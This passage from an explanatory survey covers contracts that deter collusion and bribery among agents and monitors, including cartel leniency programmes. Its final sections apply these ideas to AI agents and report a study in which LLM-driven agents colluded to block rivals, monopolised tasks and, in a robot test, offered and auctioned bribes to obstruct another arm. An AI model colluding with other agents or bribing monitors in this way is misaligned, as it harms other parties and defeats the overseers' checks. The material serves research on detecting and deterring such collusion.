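| Some, no side payments | Honesty can be the only equilibrium among the colluders |
| Some, with side payments | One honest report can be enough, but at a high price |

Payments fail against customers who coordinate after seeing the service because each then knows what the others will report. Since a customer's own experience no longer helps predict those reports, the same payments would have to favor a positive report after good service and a negative one after bad service, which is impossible.

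The principal may also want honesty to be each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is impossible once more than half of the reporters collude, because the colluders can then offset the honest reports. In simulations of 5,000 random problems, this stronger protection cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of the reporters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that point.

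The last row of the table describes one person who controls many fake accounts and cares only about their total earnings. An operator who uses several copies of one model as reviewers may face a similar problem, in which case at least one report should come from another source, such as a different model or a human. In the simulations, the cost of resisting such a person rose exponentially once they held more than half of the accounts. The payments also depend on the principal knowing how many reporters collude, and on the others being honest regardless of what they are paid.

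Unlike monitors, these customers don't need a reason to look, because they have already used the service. If looking costs 1, a monitor who skips it and always reports "good" is wrong only in the 25 per cent of cases where the service was bad. To cover the cost of looking, a truthful report must therefore pay 4 more than a false one, instead of 1 more, so the payments in the two-customer scheme have to be four times as large. Rarer faults require larger payments for the same reason that rarer planted cases do.

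### Checking in a chain

Agents can also check each other as they work, as when programmers review code that connects to their own. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) ask who should check whom. In their model, tasks lie along a line, and neighbouring tasks are likely to have the same answer. The principal knows the answer at one end. An agent learns the answer to its own task if it works, but can only guess if it shirks.

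Two neighbouring tasks have the same answer with probability m, and an agent that shirks still matches its neighbour half the time. If effort costs 1, the bonus for matching must be 1/(m − 0.5), which makes expected pay m/(m − 0.5). When m is 0.9, the bonus is 2.5 and expected pay is 2.25.

With two agents, the principal pays less if she uses a one-way chain, comparing the first agent's report with what she knows and the second agent's report with the first's. Each agent's expected pay is then 2.25. If she compared both reports with what she knows, the second agent's expected pay would rise to 2.56, because its task is further from hers and the chance of a match is only 0.82. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that a one-way chain starting with the agent whose expertise is closest to the principal's is the cheapest arrangement under which working is the only reasonable choice for everyone. The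 first agent works whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, works too.

The principal could save a little by also using the second agent's report to check the first. She would pay the first agent 2.5 only when all three answers agree, which lowers its expected pay to 2.03. But if the first agent suspects that the second will shirk, working raises its chance of the bonus only from 0.25 to 0.45. That increase is worth 0.5, less than the cost of the effort, so both may shirk. The first agent would then be worse off than if both had worked, and the second no better off, so this is a failure of trust and not collusion. The one-way chain prevents it because no agent's pay depends on an agent further down the chain.

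Secret assignments can reduce the cost further. The principal usually gives the two agents different tasks and pays them nothing, but occasionally she gives both the same task and pays a large bonus if they agree. If she duplicates tasks 10 per cent of the time, choosing each agent's usual task equally often, the bonus is about 40. As duplicates become rarer, each agent's expected pay approaches 2.0 and almost no work is repeated. Like Rahman's contract, this one requires very large payments and depends on the agents not sharing information with each other.

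Ichihashi and colleagues assume that agents don't collude, which they consider plausible where agents work remotely or communicate only through formal channels. In other settings, agents can easily exploit the chain. If the first agent shares its answer, the second can copy it and collect 2.5 without working, whereas honest work would net it 1.25. The first agent loses nothing by sharing, so even a small favour could persuade it. In a longer chain, each agent could copy the one above, and only the first would work.

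Ichihashi and colleagues suggest that if agents can talk but can't make side payments, the principal could penalise reports that match too closely. In the example, honest neighbours disagree one time in ten, while copiers never do. But copiers could match that rate by disagreeing on purpose, and the second agent would still net 2.25. If agents can pay each other, Ichihashi and colleagues expect that agents higher up the chain would need incentives that outweigh the largest bribe anyone below could offer.

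## Exploiting what colluders do not know about each other

In the contracts described so far, colluders usually knew what each of them stood to gain, so they made a deal whenever both could benefit. When they don't know this, bargaining can fail. Suppose an agent would gain 10 if a monitor suppressed its evidence. The lowest bribe the monitor would take is either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and only the monitor knows which. If the agent offers 8, the monitor always accepts and the agent keeps 2. If it offers 2, the monitor accepts half the time, so the agent keeps 4 on average. The agent therefore offers 2, and the monitor refuses half the time, even though a bribe of 8 would have left the agent better off than no deal. A principal can design contracts that make such failures more likely.

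### The colluders' own contract problem

Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, and then Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, treat collusion as a second contract problem inside the principal's. Events run in this order:

1. Each agent learns its own private information, such as its costs or how much it values a project.
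2. The principal offers a contract.
3. A third party, who wants the agents to do as well as possible in total, offers them a side contract. If either refuses, they respond to the principal's contract separately.
4. If both accept, each reports to the third party, who decides what they will tell the principal and what they will pay each other.

The third party represents whatever process lets agents collude. It can enforce the side contract but, like the principal, can't check what the agents tell it. The side contract must therefore give each agent a reason to tell it the truth. Each agent must also expect to do at least as well with the side contract as without it, and the side payments must add up to zero.

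A contract is weakly collusion-proof if the third party can do no better than leave the agents alone. "Weakly" refers partly to the assumption that an agent learns nothing about its partner when the partner refuses the side contract. Laffont and Martimort prove that the collusion-proofness principle still holds under this definition. To give collusion its best chance, they rule out the principal asking the agents what side contract they have signed, though the third party could coordinate those answers too.

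### Cross-checking reports

Laffont and Martimort apply this model to two agents who share a public good and whose private information is correlated. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, a principal can build a road at no cost and wants to collect as much as she can from the two firms that would use it. Each firm values the road at 10 or 4, with equal probability, and the two values match 80% of the time.

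If the firms don't collude, the principal can collect the road's full value by making each firm's payment depend on both reports. A firm that reports 10 pays 10. A firm that reports 4 pays 2 if the other also reports 4, and 12 if the other reports 10. A firm whose value is 4 expects to pay 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. A firm whose value is 10 but reports 4 expects to pay 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10, so it gains nothing by lying. The principal collects 14 on average, and the firms earn no rent.

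Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that even a slight correlation is enough for this, but the payments grow as the correlation weakens. If the values matched only 51 per cent of the time, a firm reporting 4 would pay 157 if the other reported 10 and receive 143 if the other reported 4.

The scheme fails if the firms collude. They can agree to always report 4, so that each pays 2. They don't need to know each other's values, because both gain whatever the values are. The principal then collects 4 instead of 14. In the 51 per cent case, she would pay the pair 286.

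If she always builds the road, the total charge has to be the same whatever the firms report, since they would otherwise choose the cheapest pair of reports. The most she can then collect is 4 from each firm, or 8 in total. She can do better by sometimes cancelling the road:

- If the reports match, she builds the road and each firm pays 4.1.
- If they differ, she doesn't build it. The firm that reported 10 pays 16.1 and the other receives 0.4.

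A firm with a value of 10 nets an average of 0.8 × 5.9 − 0.2 × 16.1 = 1.5, whether it tells the truth or claims 4. A firm with a value of 4 breaks even. The principal collects 9.7 on average.

The firms would like to agree to always submit matching reports. A firm with a value of 10 would then net 5.9 instead of 1.5, but a firm with a value of 4 would lose 0.1 and so refuse. The firm with the higher value would be willing to compensate the other, but the third party can't tell which firm is which. If it pays firms that claim a value of 4, firms with a value of 10 will make the same claim, and no side contract avoids this problem.

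The principal's advantage disappears if the firms can prove their values to each other. They can then agree that the firm with the higher value pays the other 1 whenever their values differ. Both types of firm gain, they always submit matching reports, and the principal collects 8.2.

The contract is wasteful even when it works, because one time in five the principal cancels a road worth 14. It also fails if firms have limited liability, since a firm may owe 16.1 for a road the principal never builds.

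Laffont and Martimort find that how much the colluders' ignorance helps the principal depends on how strongly their values are correlated. When the values almost always match, she loses little by cancelling the project after a mismatch, and she does nearly as well as she would without collusion. If the colluders could verify each other's values, she would have to choose the same project size for nearly every combination of reports. When the correlation is weak, their ignorance doesn't help her. She has to guard against the same joint lies as if they shared their information, so she builds a smaller project unless both report high values, and agents with high values keep a rent. When the correlation is zero, collusion leaves her no worse off, because she could not have cross-checked the reports even without it.

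### Selling the whole job to the agents

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) shows that a principal can often make collusion harmless by selling the whole job to the agents as a group.

In their example, a buyer needs a good from one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the supplier with the lower bid wins and is paid the amount the other bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. But the suppliers can collude by deciding beforehand who will win and having the other bid 1, so the buyer pays 1.

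In Che and Kim's auction, the lower bidder still supplies the good, but the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the winner its bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The first supplier receives 0.6 and keeps 0.3 after its costs, while the second receives 0.67, pays 0.6 and keeps 0.07. The suppliers cannot gain by colluding, because their combined profit is always 2/3 minus the cost of production, and the supplier with the lower cost already produces the good.

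The argument is harder when the principal wants something that is inefficient for the group. Now suppose the two firms' values for the road are independent. Without collusion, the principal's best plan is to build the road unless both firms report 4. A firm that reports 10 pays 7, and a firm that reports 4 pays 4 if she builds the road. This plan raises 9 on average, but two firms with values of 10 could together save 3 if one of them claimed a value of 4.

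To prevent this, she can charge the firms a fixed total of 9 and set the payments between them so that each expects the same as before. The firms would now prefer to have the road built every time, since it costs nothing to build. But if it were always built, every firm would claim the lower value, so the third party couldn't charge either firm more than 4 on average. It would raise only 8 of the 9 that the firms owe.

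In general, let S be the total value of a plan and R the least rent that keeps agents truthful under it. The most the principal can earn without collusion is V, the largest possible value of S − R. If she charges the group V, the colluders have S − V left and need at least R to keep each other truthful. They can therefore carry out a plan only if

S − V ≥ R, which is the same as S − R ≥ V,

and no plan does better than V. The colluders can only choose a plan that would have served the principal equally well.

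The principal doesn't need to know who leads the coalition or how its members divide their gains. If the agents' information is independent and her original plan gives each agent a reason to tell the truth whatever the others report, she only has to identify two of the colluders. Those two then bear the risk in her payments to everyone else. The result also holds in most standard settings when one of two agents, rather than a neutral third party, proposes the side contract.

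When agents' information is correlated, the principal generally cannot collect everything from two colluding agents, which fits what Laffont and Martimort found. If each agent has two possible types, the contract contains 8 payments but must satisfy 12 equations. Adding a third agent with three possible types gives 36 payments and 29 equations, and Che and Kim show that a solution then nearly always exists. The principal can therefore cross-check reports and collect everything, even if the agents collude. Che and Kim leave open whether she can do so when only some of the agents collude.

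The contract, like selling the firm to a monitor, works less well if the agents are risk-averse or short of money. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. The agents must commit themselves before they begin to collude, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

### Colluding on whether to take part

The two suppliers jointly lose money whenever both of their costs exceed 2/3, which happens one time in nine. If they can compare costs before signing the contract, they will refuse it in those cases, and the buyer will go without the good.

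Pavlov (2008), in *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, looks for auctions that withstand such refusals. In his example, a seller has one good and two bidders, whose values for it are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without collusion, she does best by selling to the bidder with the higher value if that value is above 1/2, and otherwise keeping the good. This earns her 5/12 (about 0.417) on average. Three auctions earn this average when the bidders don't collude, but they perform differently against a cartel.

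The first is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. The cartel submits only one serious bid, so the seller never receives more than the reserve price. She still sells three times in four, but her average revenue falls to 0.375.

The second applies Che and Kim's idea. Each bidder pays a fixed fee of 5/24, and all further payments are between the bidders. The seller earns 0.417 as long as the bidders sign up before colluding. If they collude first and refuse to take part whenever both values are below 5/12, her revenue falls to about 0.344, which is less than in the second-price auction.

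The third charges a fixed price of 5/9 only if there is a sale. If just one bidder takes part, it pays the seller 5/9 and gets the good. If both take part, the higher bidder gets the good and pays its own bid to the loser, who pays the seller 5/9. In equilibrium, bidders take part only if their value is above 1/2, so the seller again makes a sale three times in four and earns 0.417.

In the third auction, a cartel would like to buy only when the higher value is above 5/9, because any other purchase costs more than it is worth. But a bidder with a value of 1 would refuse to join, because it expects to net 0.375 by bidding separately and only about 0.360 under that plan. The cartel can't use a special payment to persuade it to join, because bidders with other values would also claim a value of 1 to get the payment.

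Pavlov finds that the seller can avoid all losses from collusion in some settings and reduce them in others. He assumes that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which the seller knows. Like Laffont and Martimort's third party, his cartel can't verify its members' values.

### Wages that the agent cannot see

All of these contracts rely on private information that the agents already have. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) suggest that the principal can instead create private information by paying monitors different wages and not telling the agent how much its monitor earns.

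In the model, an agent chooses whether to misbehave, and a monitor sees what it did. The agent can then offer the monitor a bribe to destroy the evidence. If the monitor reports the agent, the agent pays a penalty. If the principal later discovers that the monitor lied, the monitor loses its wage, but by then it is too late to punish the agent.

Suppose wrongdoing gains the agent 6, the penalty is 10, and the principal always discovers a monitor's lie. (If she discovered only half of all lies, every wage below would have to double.) An honest monitor would report truthfully without a wage, but a corruptible one accepts any bribe larger than the wage it would lose by lying. As with the earlier reward for proof, a fixed wage that the agent knows must therefore match the largest bribe the agent could profitably offer, which is 6 here.

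Now suppose the agent doesn't know the wage, and let F(b) be the chance that it is below b. An agent that does wrong and offers b nets 6 − b if the monitor accepts, and 6 − 10 = −4 if it refuses. On average it nets

F(b)(6 − b) − 4(1 − F(b)) = (10 − b)F(b) − 4.

Wrongdoing doesn't pay if this is zero or less for every bribe the agent might offer, which requires

F(b) ≤ 4/(10 − b) for every b between 0 and 6.

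The principal wants the lowest wages this condition allows, so she sets F(b) = 4/(10 − b). The table shows the resulting wages.

| Wage | Share of monitors paid this much or less |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 6 | 100% |

No offer makes wrongdoing profitable. For example, an agent that offers 2 succeeds half the time and nets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 on average. If it offers 5, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and still nets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

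The average wage is the sum, over all levels from 0 to 6, of the share of monitors who earn more than that level:

∫₀⁶ [1 − 4/(10 − w)] dw = 6 − 4 ln(10/4) = 6 − 4 ln 2.5 ≈ 2.33.

The principal therefore saves about 61 per cent compared with the fixed wage. A cruder scheme with only two wages pays 40 per cent of monitors nothing and the rest 6. It costs 3.6 on average and saves 40 per cent.

Secret wages save money because an agent that does not know a monitor's wage must either offer a bribe large enough for any monitor, which uses up its whole gain, or offer less and risk the penalty. Ortner and Chassang compare the best-paid monitors to undercover officers. In a New York operation, police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could not easily tell the officers from real inspectors, so every bribe carried a risk.

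### What the monitor can reveal, and who makes the offer

The scheme fails if the agent learns the wage, because it can then offer each monitor a bribe just large enough to be accepted. These bribes average 2.33, leaving the agent 3.67 from wrongdoing. To deter it, the principal has to return to a wage of 6 for everyone.

The agent has no reason to believe a monitor's unproven claim about its wage, because a monitor on a low wage would like to claim a high one to get a larger bribe. Ortner and Chassang show that the principal still benefits from secret wages however the monitor and agent bargain, as long as the monitor can't prove what it earns, for example by showing a payslip.

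They therefore suggest that the principal vary how closely she checks each monitor instead of varying its wage, since the rate of checking is unlikely to be written in a document the monitor could show to others. For example, she could pay every monitor 6 and check each one's reports with a different probability, averaging about 39 per cent. The agent would face the same uncertainty as with varied wages, and honest monitors would all earn the same. But each monitor must know its own probability of being checked. Otherwise, a risk-neutral monitor would respond only to the average probability, and varying the probability would deter bribery no better than checking every monitor at the average rate.

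The principal must also keep to her plan. Once agents believe that some monitors earn 6, she has a reason to pay all of the monitors nothing. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total wage budget before deciding how to divide it.

The calculation so far assumes that the agent makes a single offer, which the monitor accepts or refuses. If the monitor makes the offer, it demands the full 10, since the agent has already done wrong and would pay that much to avoid the penalty. The agent then ends up with −4 whether it pays or not, so wrongdoing isn't worthwhile even if the monitor earns no wage. If each side is equally likely to make the offer, a fixed wage of 2 is enough to deter wrongdoing, and the best random wage averages about 0.21. A monitor with this much bargaining power may also extort money from innocent agents, but Ortner and Chassang find that random incentives may still reduce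 the cost of corruption in that case. They report similar results when the agent and the monitor bargain before the wrongdoing.

### When monitors already have secrets

Monitors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and an agent may not know how much its own monitor minds. Ortner and Chassang show that adding a secret wage can then help or harm the principal, depending on how this dislike is distributed among monitors.

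Suppose the penalty is still 10, the principal can afford an average wage of 2, and a monitor's scruples are worth between 0 and 10 to it. The principal can pay every monitor 2, or pay a random half of them 4 and the rest nothing. If the share of monitors whose scruples are worth less than x is √(x/10), most monitors have weak scruples. The fixed wage then deters agents that would gain less than 7.25 from wrongdoing, and the random wage raises this limit to 7.44. If the share is (x/10)², most monitors have strong scruples. The limit is then 9.24 with the fixed wage and 9.13 with the random wage.

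In the second case, an agent has to offer a large bribe to have much chance of succeeding. Monitors paid nothing become much easier to bribe, and this outweighs the extra difficulty of bribing those paid 4. As a rule of thumb, some form of random pay helps if agents' best bribe under a fixed wage is no more than half the penalty. In the example, that bribe is 4.67 when scruples are weak and 7.33 when they are strong.

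A principal who doesn't know her monitors' scruples can't judge random pay by the number of reports of wrongdoing, because reports may fall either when agents behave better or when they bribe more successfully. Ortner and Chassang propose a different test for principals who already pay a range of wages. Suppose monitors earning 0, 3 and 6 report wrongdoing in 1, 2 and 6 per cent of cases. If the principal moved equal numbers of those earning 3 to each of the other two wages, her budget would stay the same. Until agents adjusted, the monitors she moved would report wrongdoing in 3.5 per cent of cases instead of 2. That rise means the monitors as a group have become harder to bribe, so a small change of this kind will reduce wrongdoing once agents respond. The test assumes that random pay doesn't itself change monitors' attitudes, for example by making them feel unfairly treated.

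### When colluders share everything

Colluders who share all their information and can enforce a side contract act like a single party. The table compares what the principal achieves in the examples above. In the last column, colluders share everything before they respond to her contract, and she plans for this.

| Example | No collusion | Collusion with private information | Collusion with all information shared |
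|---|---|---|---|
| Road, correlated values: average revenue | 14 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Road, independent values: average revenue | 9 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Auction: average revenue | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.385 |
| Monitoring: average wage | 0 | 2.33 | 6 |

In the road and auction examples, the principal does best against a fully informed pair by offering them one take-it-or-leave-it price. For the road, that price is 14, which the firms pay unless both have a value of 4. In the auction, it is about 0.58.

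The principal is usually worse off when the firms share information with each other, but she is better off if their values are independent. Firms with private information understate what the road is worth to them, and she has to leave them a rent or cancel the road to limit this. If the firms know each other's values, neither can claim a low value to make the other pay more, so she can charge the pair for their joint gain. As in Itoh's model of co-workers who see each other's effort, side contracts can help the principal when they use information she lacks.

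The amount she collects also depends on when the firms share their information. If the firms with independent values sign Che and Kim's contract before sharing, they owe her 9 whatever they learn. If they share first, they refuse the contract when both have a value of 4, and she collects only 6.75 on average.

Secret wages stop deterring collusion as soon as the monitor can prove its wage to the agent. A principal who uses copies of one model as both agent and monitor may find it especially hard to keep the monitor's wage secret from the agent.

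## Rewarding agents who report their partners

Secret wages deter bribery because the agent can't tell which monitors would accept. A principal can also turn colluders against each other openly by promising a reward to the first to report the others. She may not need a monitor for this, since the colluders already have the evidence.

An agent that is deciding whether to report its partner does better by reporting if

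R + P > G + L,

where R is the reward, P is the penalties it would otherwise expect to pay and which the principal forgives, G is its share of the future gains from colluding, and L is what it expects to lose through retaliation.

The two agents who shirk together under the relative bonus of 25 each gain 2 a period. Suppose the principal has a one-in-ten chance each period of discovering them on her own, and when she does, she takes a fine of 10 from each agent's deposit and stops them from colluding again. With a discount factor of 0.9, a silent agent can expect future gains of 2/0.19 = 10.5 and fines of 1/0.19 = 5.3. (The 0.19 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, which accounts for discounting and the chance of discovery.) If the principal only forgives the informer's fine, an agent that informs would give up 10.5 to save 5.3, so it stays silent. She has to add a reward of more than 5.3, plus enough to cover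 any retaliation, and can pay it out of the partner's fine.

A smaller reward can still start a race to report. Suppose the reward is 5, and a coin toss decides who was first if both agents report. An agent that is certain its partner will stay silent also stays silent. But a silent agent pays 10 if its partner reports, so it should report if it thinks the chance of its partner reporting this period is above about 3 per cent. If the principal forgave the fine but paid no reward, that threshold would be 51 per cent.

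An agent that reports its partner can also cheat that partner in the same period by secretly working. It then nets 5.0 from the relative bonus, instead of the 1.0 it would get if both worked, and a reward of 1.3 is enough to make it report.

### What cartel programmes have achieved

Competition authorities rely on this race to uncover cartels. Since 1993 the United States has promised immunity only to the first member of a cartel to confess. The European Union has a similar policy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes the example of a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

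It is hard to tell how many cartels such programmes prevent, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred the effect from all US cartel indictments over 20 years. Discoveries should rise at first if a programme helps an authority catch existing cartels, and later fall if it also deters new ones. Miller's results were consistent with both effects.

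Other field evidence is weaker. Levenstein and Suslow analysed more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that stronger amnesty had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. Cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, as the theory of repeated games predicts if high rates make firms less patient. In a 2009 study, Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its amnesty programme in 1996.

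Laboratory experiments avoid the counting problem. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had pairs of subjects act as competing firms and choose prices from 0 to 12. If both charged 3, the competitive price, each earned 100. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but a subject who undercut that price by charging 7 earned 296 and left the other with 20. A pair formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, but their agreements weren't binding. Subjects played repeatedly, with a constant chance each period of getting a new partner. Where the rules allowed reporting, subjects could report a cartel before prices became public, which let them undercut their partner safely, or afterwards, which let them punish a partner who had undercut them.

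In the experiment, fines reduced the number of cartels compared with no enforcement, but average prices rose because the remaining cartels charged more. Subjects reported the cartel to punish partners who undercut them, even though they had to pay a fine too, and this threat held cartels together. Immunity for the first informer further reduced the number of cartels and lowered prices, but not below their level without enforcement. When the informer also received a reward, financed by the other firm's fine, average prices fell to the competitive level.

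An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found that rewards deterred no more cartels than immunity did. Its subjects played only once, in groups of three. Bigoni and colleagues think rewards did better in their own experiment because subjects played repeatedly and had time to learn. Their subjects were students playing a simple pricing game rather than firms, but their result suggests that the size of the payment matters and that forgiveness alone may not be enough.

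### When leniency makes collusion cheaper

Leniency lowers the fines that colluders expect to pay, so a badly designed programme can encourage collusion. In the running example, suppose the fine is 25. The principal discovers the pair one period in ten, so each agent expects to pay 2.5 a period for a gain of 2, and collusion is unprofitable. If she halves the fine for agents who confess after she discovers them, the expected fine falls to 1.25 and collusion becomes profitable.

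Chen and Harrington, in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation and the Cartel Price Path*, model cartels whose chance of detection and penalty both depend on prices. In this model, full leniency always makes collusion harder, while partial leniency can make it easier than no leniency would.

Emons finds that a leniency programme deters collusion more than having no programme if it forgives only cartel members who come forward before an investigation begins. Also forgiving those who come forward later works even better, but only if firms are impatient enough. A principal with patient agents should therefore reward them for reporting collusion she doesn't know about, but not for confessing to what she has already found.

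### Staged collusion and false accusations

A generous reward gives agents a reason to collude just to collect it. If the principal offers 12 and the fine is 10, two agents can stage an agreement, have one report the other, and split the remaining 2. If they also shirk together for a period first, they gain another 4, so any reward above 6 makes the scheme profitable. The principal should therefore keep the reward below the fines she collects from the others, minus what the group has gained so far. With a fine of 10, the reward must be above 5.3 to get agents to report and below 6 to keep the scheme unprofitable. A fine of 12 widens the range to between 4.2 and 8.

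This limit prevents the pair from profiting jointly, but one agent may still lure another into colluding and then report it. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, most of the cartels that still formed under rewards were attempts to do this, and their members systematically reported them. Such traps may help the principal, because an agent that suspects one will refuse to collude, but they help her less if agents set traps instead of working.

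Rewards also tempt agents to accuse innocent colleagues. The usual reply is to require a deposit, D, that an informer forfeits if the principal rejects its report. If she wrongly accepts a false report with probability e, lying doesn't pay as long as

eR < (1 − e)D.

With a reward of 6, a deposit of about 0.32 is enough to deter false reports if the principal accepts one in 20 of them, but it has to exceed 3 if she accepts one in three. A large deposit can also discourage honest reports, because an agent with true but incomplete evidence risks losing it and may keep quiet. The principal gains more by checking reports well than by raising the deposit.

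### Acting on reports without exposing the informer

Retaliation is harder to prevent, because a principal who acts on a report often reveals that somebody made one. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies a monitor who sees an agent misbehave but can't prove it. The agent threatens to harm the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after reports, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported it, so it can retaliate only when the monitor has spoken. If the threat works, the monitor stays silent and the agent never has to carry it out. A principal who responds too readily to reports will therefore stop receiving them.

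She can avoid this by responding with some randomness, so that she sometimes ignores a report and sometimes intervenes without one. Let p₁ be the chance that she intervenes after a report and p₀ the chance that she intervenes without one. If reporting is worth b to the monitor and retaliation would cost it L, the monitor reports as long as

b ≥ (p₁ − p₀)L.

Suppose the monitor gains b = 2 by reporting and loses L = 10 if it suffers retaliation. If the principal always intervenes after a report and never without one, the monitor would lose 10 to gain 2. If she instead intervenes after 60 per cent of reports and in 40 per cent of cases without a report, reporting raises the chance of retaliation by only 20 percentage points. The monitor's expected loss from reporting is then 2, which equals its gain, so it is willing to report. If wrongdoing gains the agent 6 and a guilty agent loses 10 when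 the principal intervenes, the agent's expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which cancels the gain from wrongdoing.

Threatening the monitor also becomes less attractive to the agent, because it faces an intervention 40 per cent of the time even if the monitor stays silent. It must then either punish a monitor who kept quiet or let the threat lapse. But this protection requires the principal to leave four in ten true reports unanswered and to investigate many agents who did nothing wrong. If the monitor would lose 20 instead of 10 from retaliation, the probabilities of intervention with and without a report could differ by only 10 percentage points, and the principal would have to investigate even more innocent agents.

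Randomness can also protect a colluder that reports its partner. If the principal acts only on reports, the partner knows at once who betrayed it. If she also runs random audits that catch as many pairs as reports do, the partner can infer only a one-half chance that it was betrayed.

### A reporting scheme for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues propose applying leniency to AI agents. The first agent to break with a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would keep its earnings and escape any penalty, while agents that disclosed later or incompletely would receive less. An informer could also reveal information an overseer might never find, such as the key to a hidden code. They think the method would work particularly well against tacit collusion, which seems doubtful because tacit colluders have no agreement to hand over. AI agents can also evade penalties more easily than firms can, because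 an operator can copy, alter or restart an agent at almost no cost and present it as a new one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, have built such a scheme for embodied agents, meaning robots and vehicles that AI models control. It works as follows:

1. Each agent posts an honesty deposit, D, when it joins. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, holds the money.
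2. A colluder who wants to report its partners posts a second deposit of the same size from an anonymous, single-use account.
3. It sends encrypted evidence to the system manager with a ring signature, which proves that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one.
4. The manager watches whether the accused agents go on to behave as the report predicted.
5. If they do, they lose their honesty deposits. The informer gets its own money back and receives the deposits of the others. If they don't, it loses its reporting deposit.

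Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it is made before the collusion begins to cause damage. To outsiders, the informer appears to lose its honesty deposit like the others.

The main theorem states how large D must be. Suppose there are M tasks, each worth u to an agent after costs, and n colluders manage to take them all. Each colluder earns Mu/n, while an informer receives (n − 1)D. Reporting pays at least as much if D ≥ Mu/[n(n − 1)], which is hardest to satisfy when n is 2. The theorem therefore requires

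D ≥ Mu/2,

and concludes that every rational agent would rather report than collude. This bound is stricter than necessary in one way, because it counts all of a colluder's income as a gain from colluding, including what it would have earned honestly. It is too lax in another, since it leaves out what colluders save by claiming pay for work they didn't do, although an earlier step in the derivation includes this.

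Three further theorems cover attacks on the scheme. One states that false and late reports are unprofitable, provided the manager rarely accepts a false report. Another states that smart contracts transfer the money correctly, provided the blockchain is secure. The third covers colluders who demand collateral from each other and confiscate it from anyone who informs. It requires the reward to exceed the collateral, but Liu and colleagues note that the colluders, who choose the collateral, would set it above the reward. The defence therefore depends on colluders not finding out who informed.

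An informer's partners may work out who reported them even if the manager keeps the report secret. In a conspiracy of two, the silent member has only one obvious suspect, although an outsider guessing among ten agents in the system would have a one-in-ten chance of being right. Larger groups could agree that everyone's collateral goes to an outsider if the manager ever punishes them. An informer would then lose its collateral even if nobody identified it.

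The manager's check can also fail when a report is true. The informer must report before the damage starts, but the manager confirms the report by seeing the plan carried out. If the accused learn of the report and behave honestly, the informer forfeits its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that colluders who back out would owe the informer their collateral, but this protects the informer only if the colluders posted collateral.

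The proofs also assume that the manager is honest and that agents are independent, rational and interested only in their own payoffs. According to the paper, the scheme may work less well with irrational or malicious agents, or when colluders can coordinate strongly outside the system.

### How the agents responded

In the simulations, ten agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2 competed for 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. Without collusion, they completed 70.5 per cent of the tasks. Completion fell to 62.3 per cent when two agents colluded to block the others' way, and returned to about 70.5 per cent when one of the two reported the plan. In another form of collusion, agents deferred to each other to monopolise tasks, which raised completion slightly but shut others out. Honest agents earned about 7,000, while agents that made false reports earned about 6,000 because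 they lost a deposit of 1,000. The reports were built into the set-up, so these comparisons show the effect of a report but not whether agents choose to make one.

More informative tests varied the honesty deposit and measured how often agents colluded. With no deposit, they always colluded. With the models at their least random setting, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the most random setting, collusion fell close to zero for all three models only when the deposit reached 3,000 to 4,000.

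Removing either anonymity or the reward made collusion more common, so the models responded to both as well as to penalties. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63 to 85 per cent. Without the reward, ChatGPT's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53 to 67 per cent, and DeepSeek still colluded 53 per cent of the time at a deposit of 4,000.

It is less clear that the agents responded for the reason the theorem gives. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of 2,000, but with 1,000 tasks at 100 each, the theorem would require 50,000 even if the tasks cost nothing to do. They also report that their scheme kept accuracy at its normal level on eight standard benchmarks, while two systems that detect attacks and then recover let accuracy drop first. Accuracy would stay normal if no agent ever attacked, so this result is little evidence of how the scheme would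 handle an attacker that doesn't mind losing its deposit.

In a physical test, two robot arms competed to pick up two red blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. When the prompts included the scheme's rules, the models declined to collude, and several said they would report anyone who tried.

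### Whether silence survives repeated play

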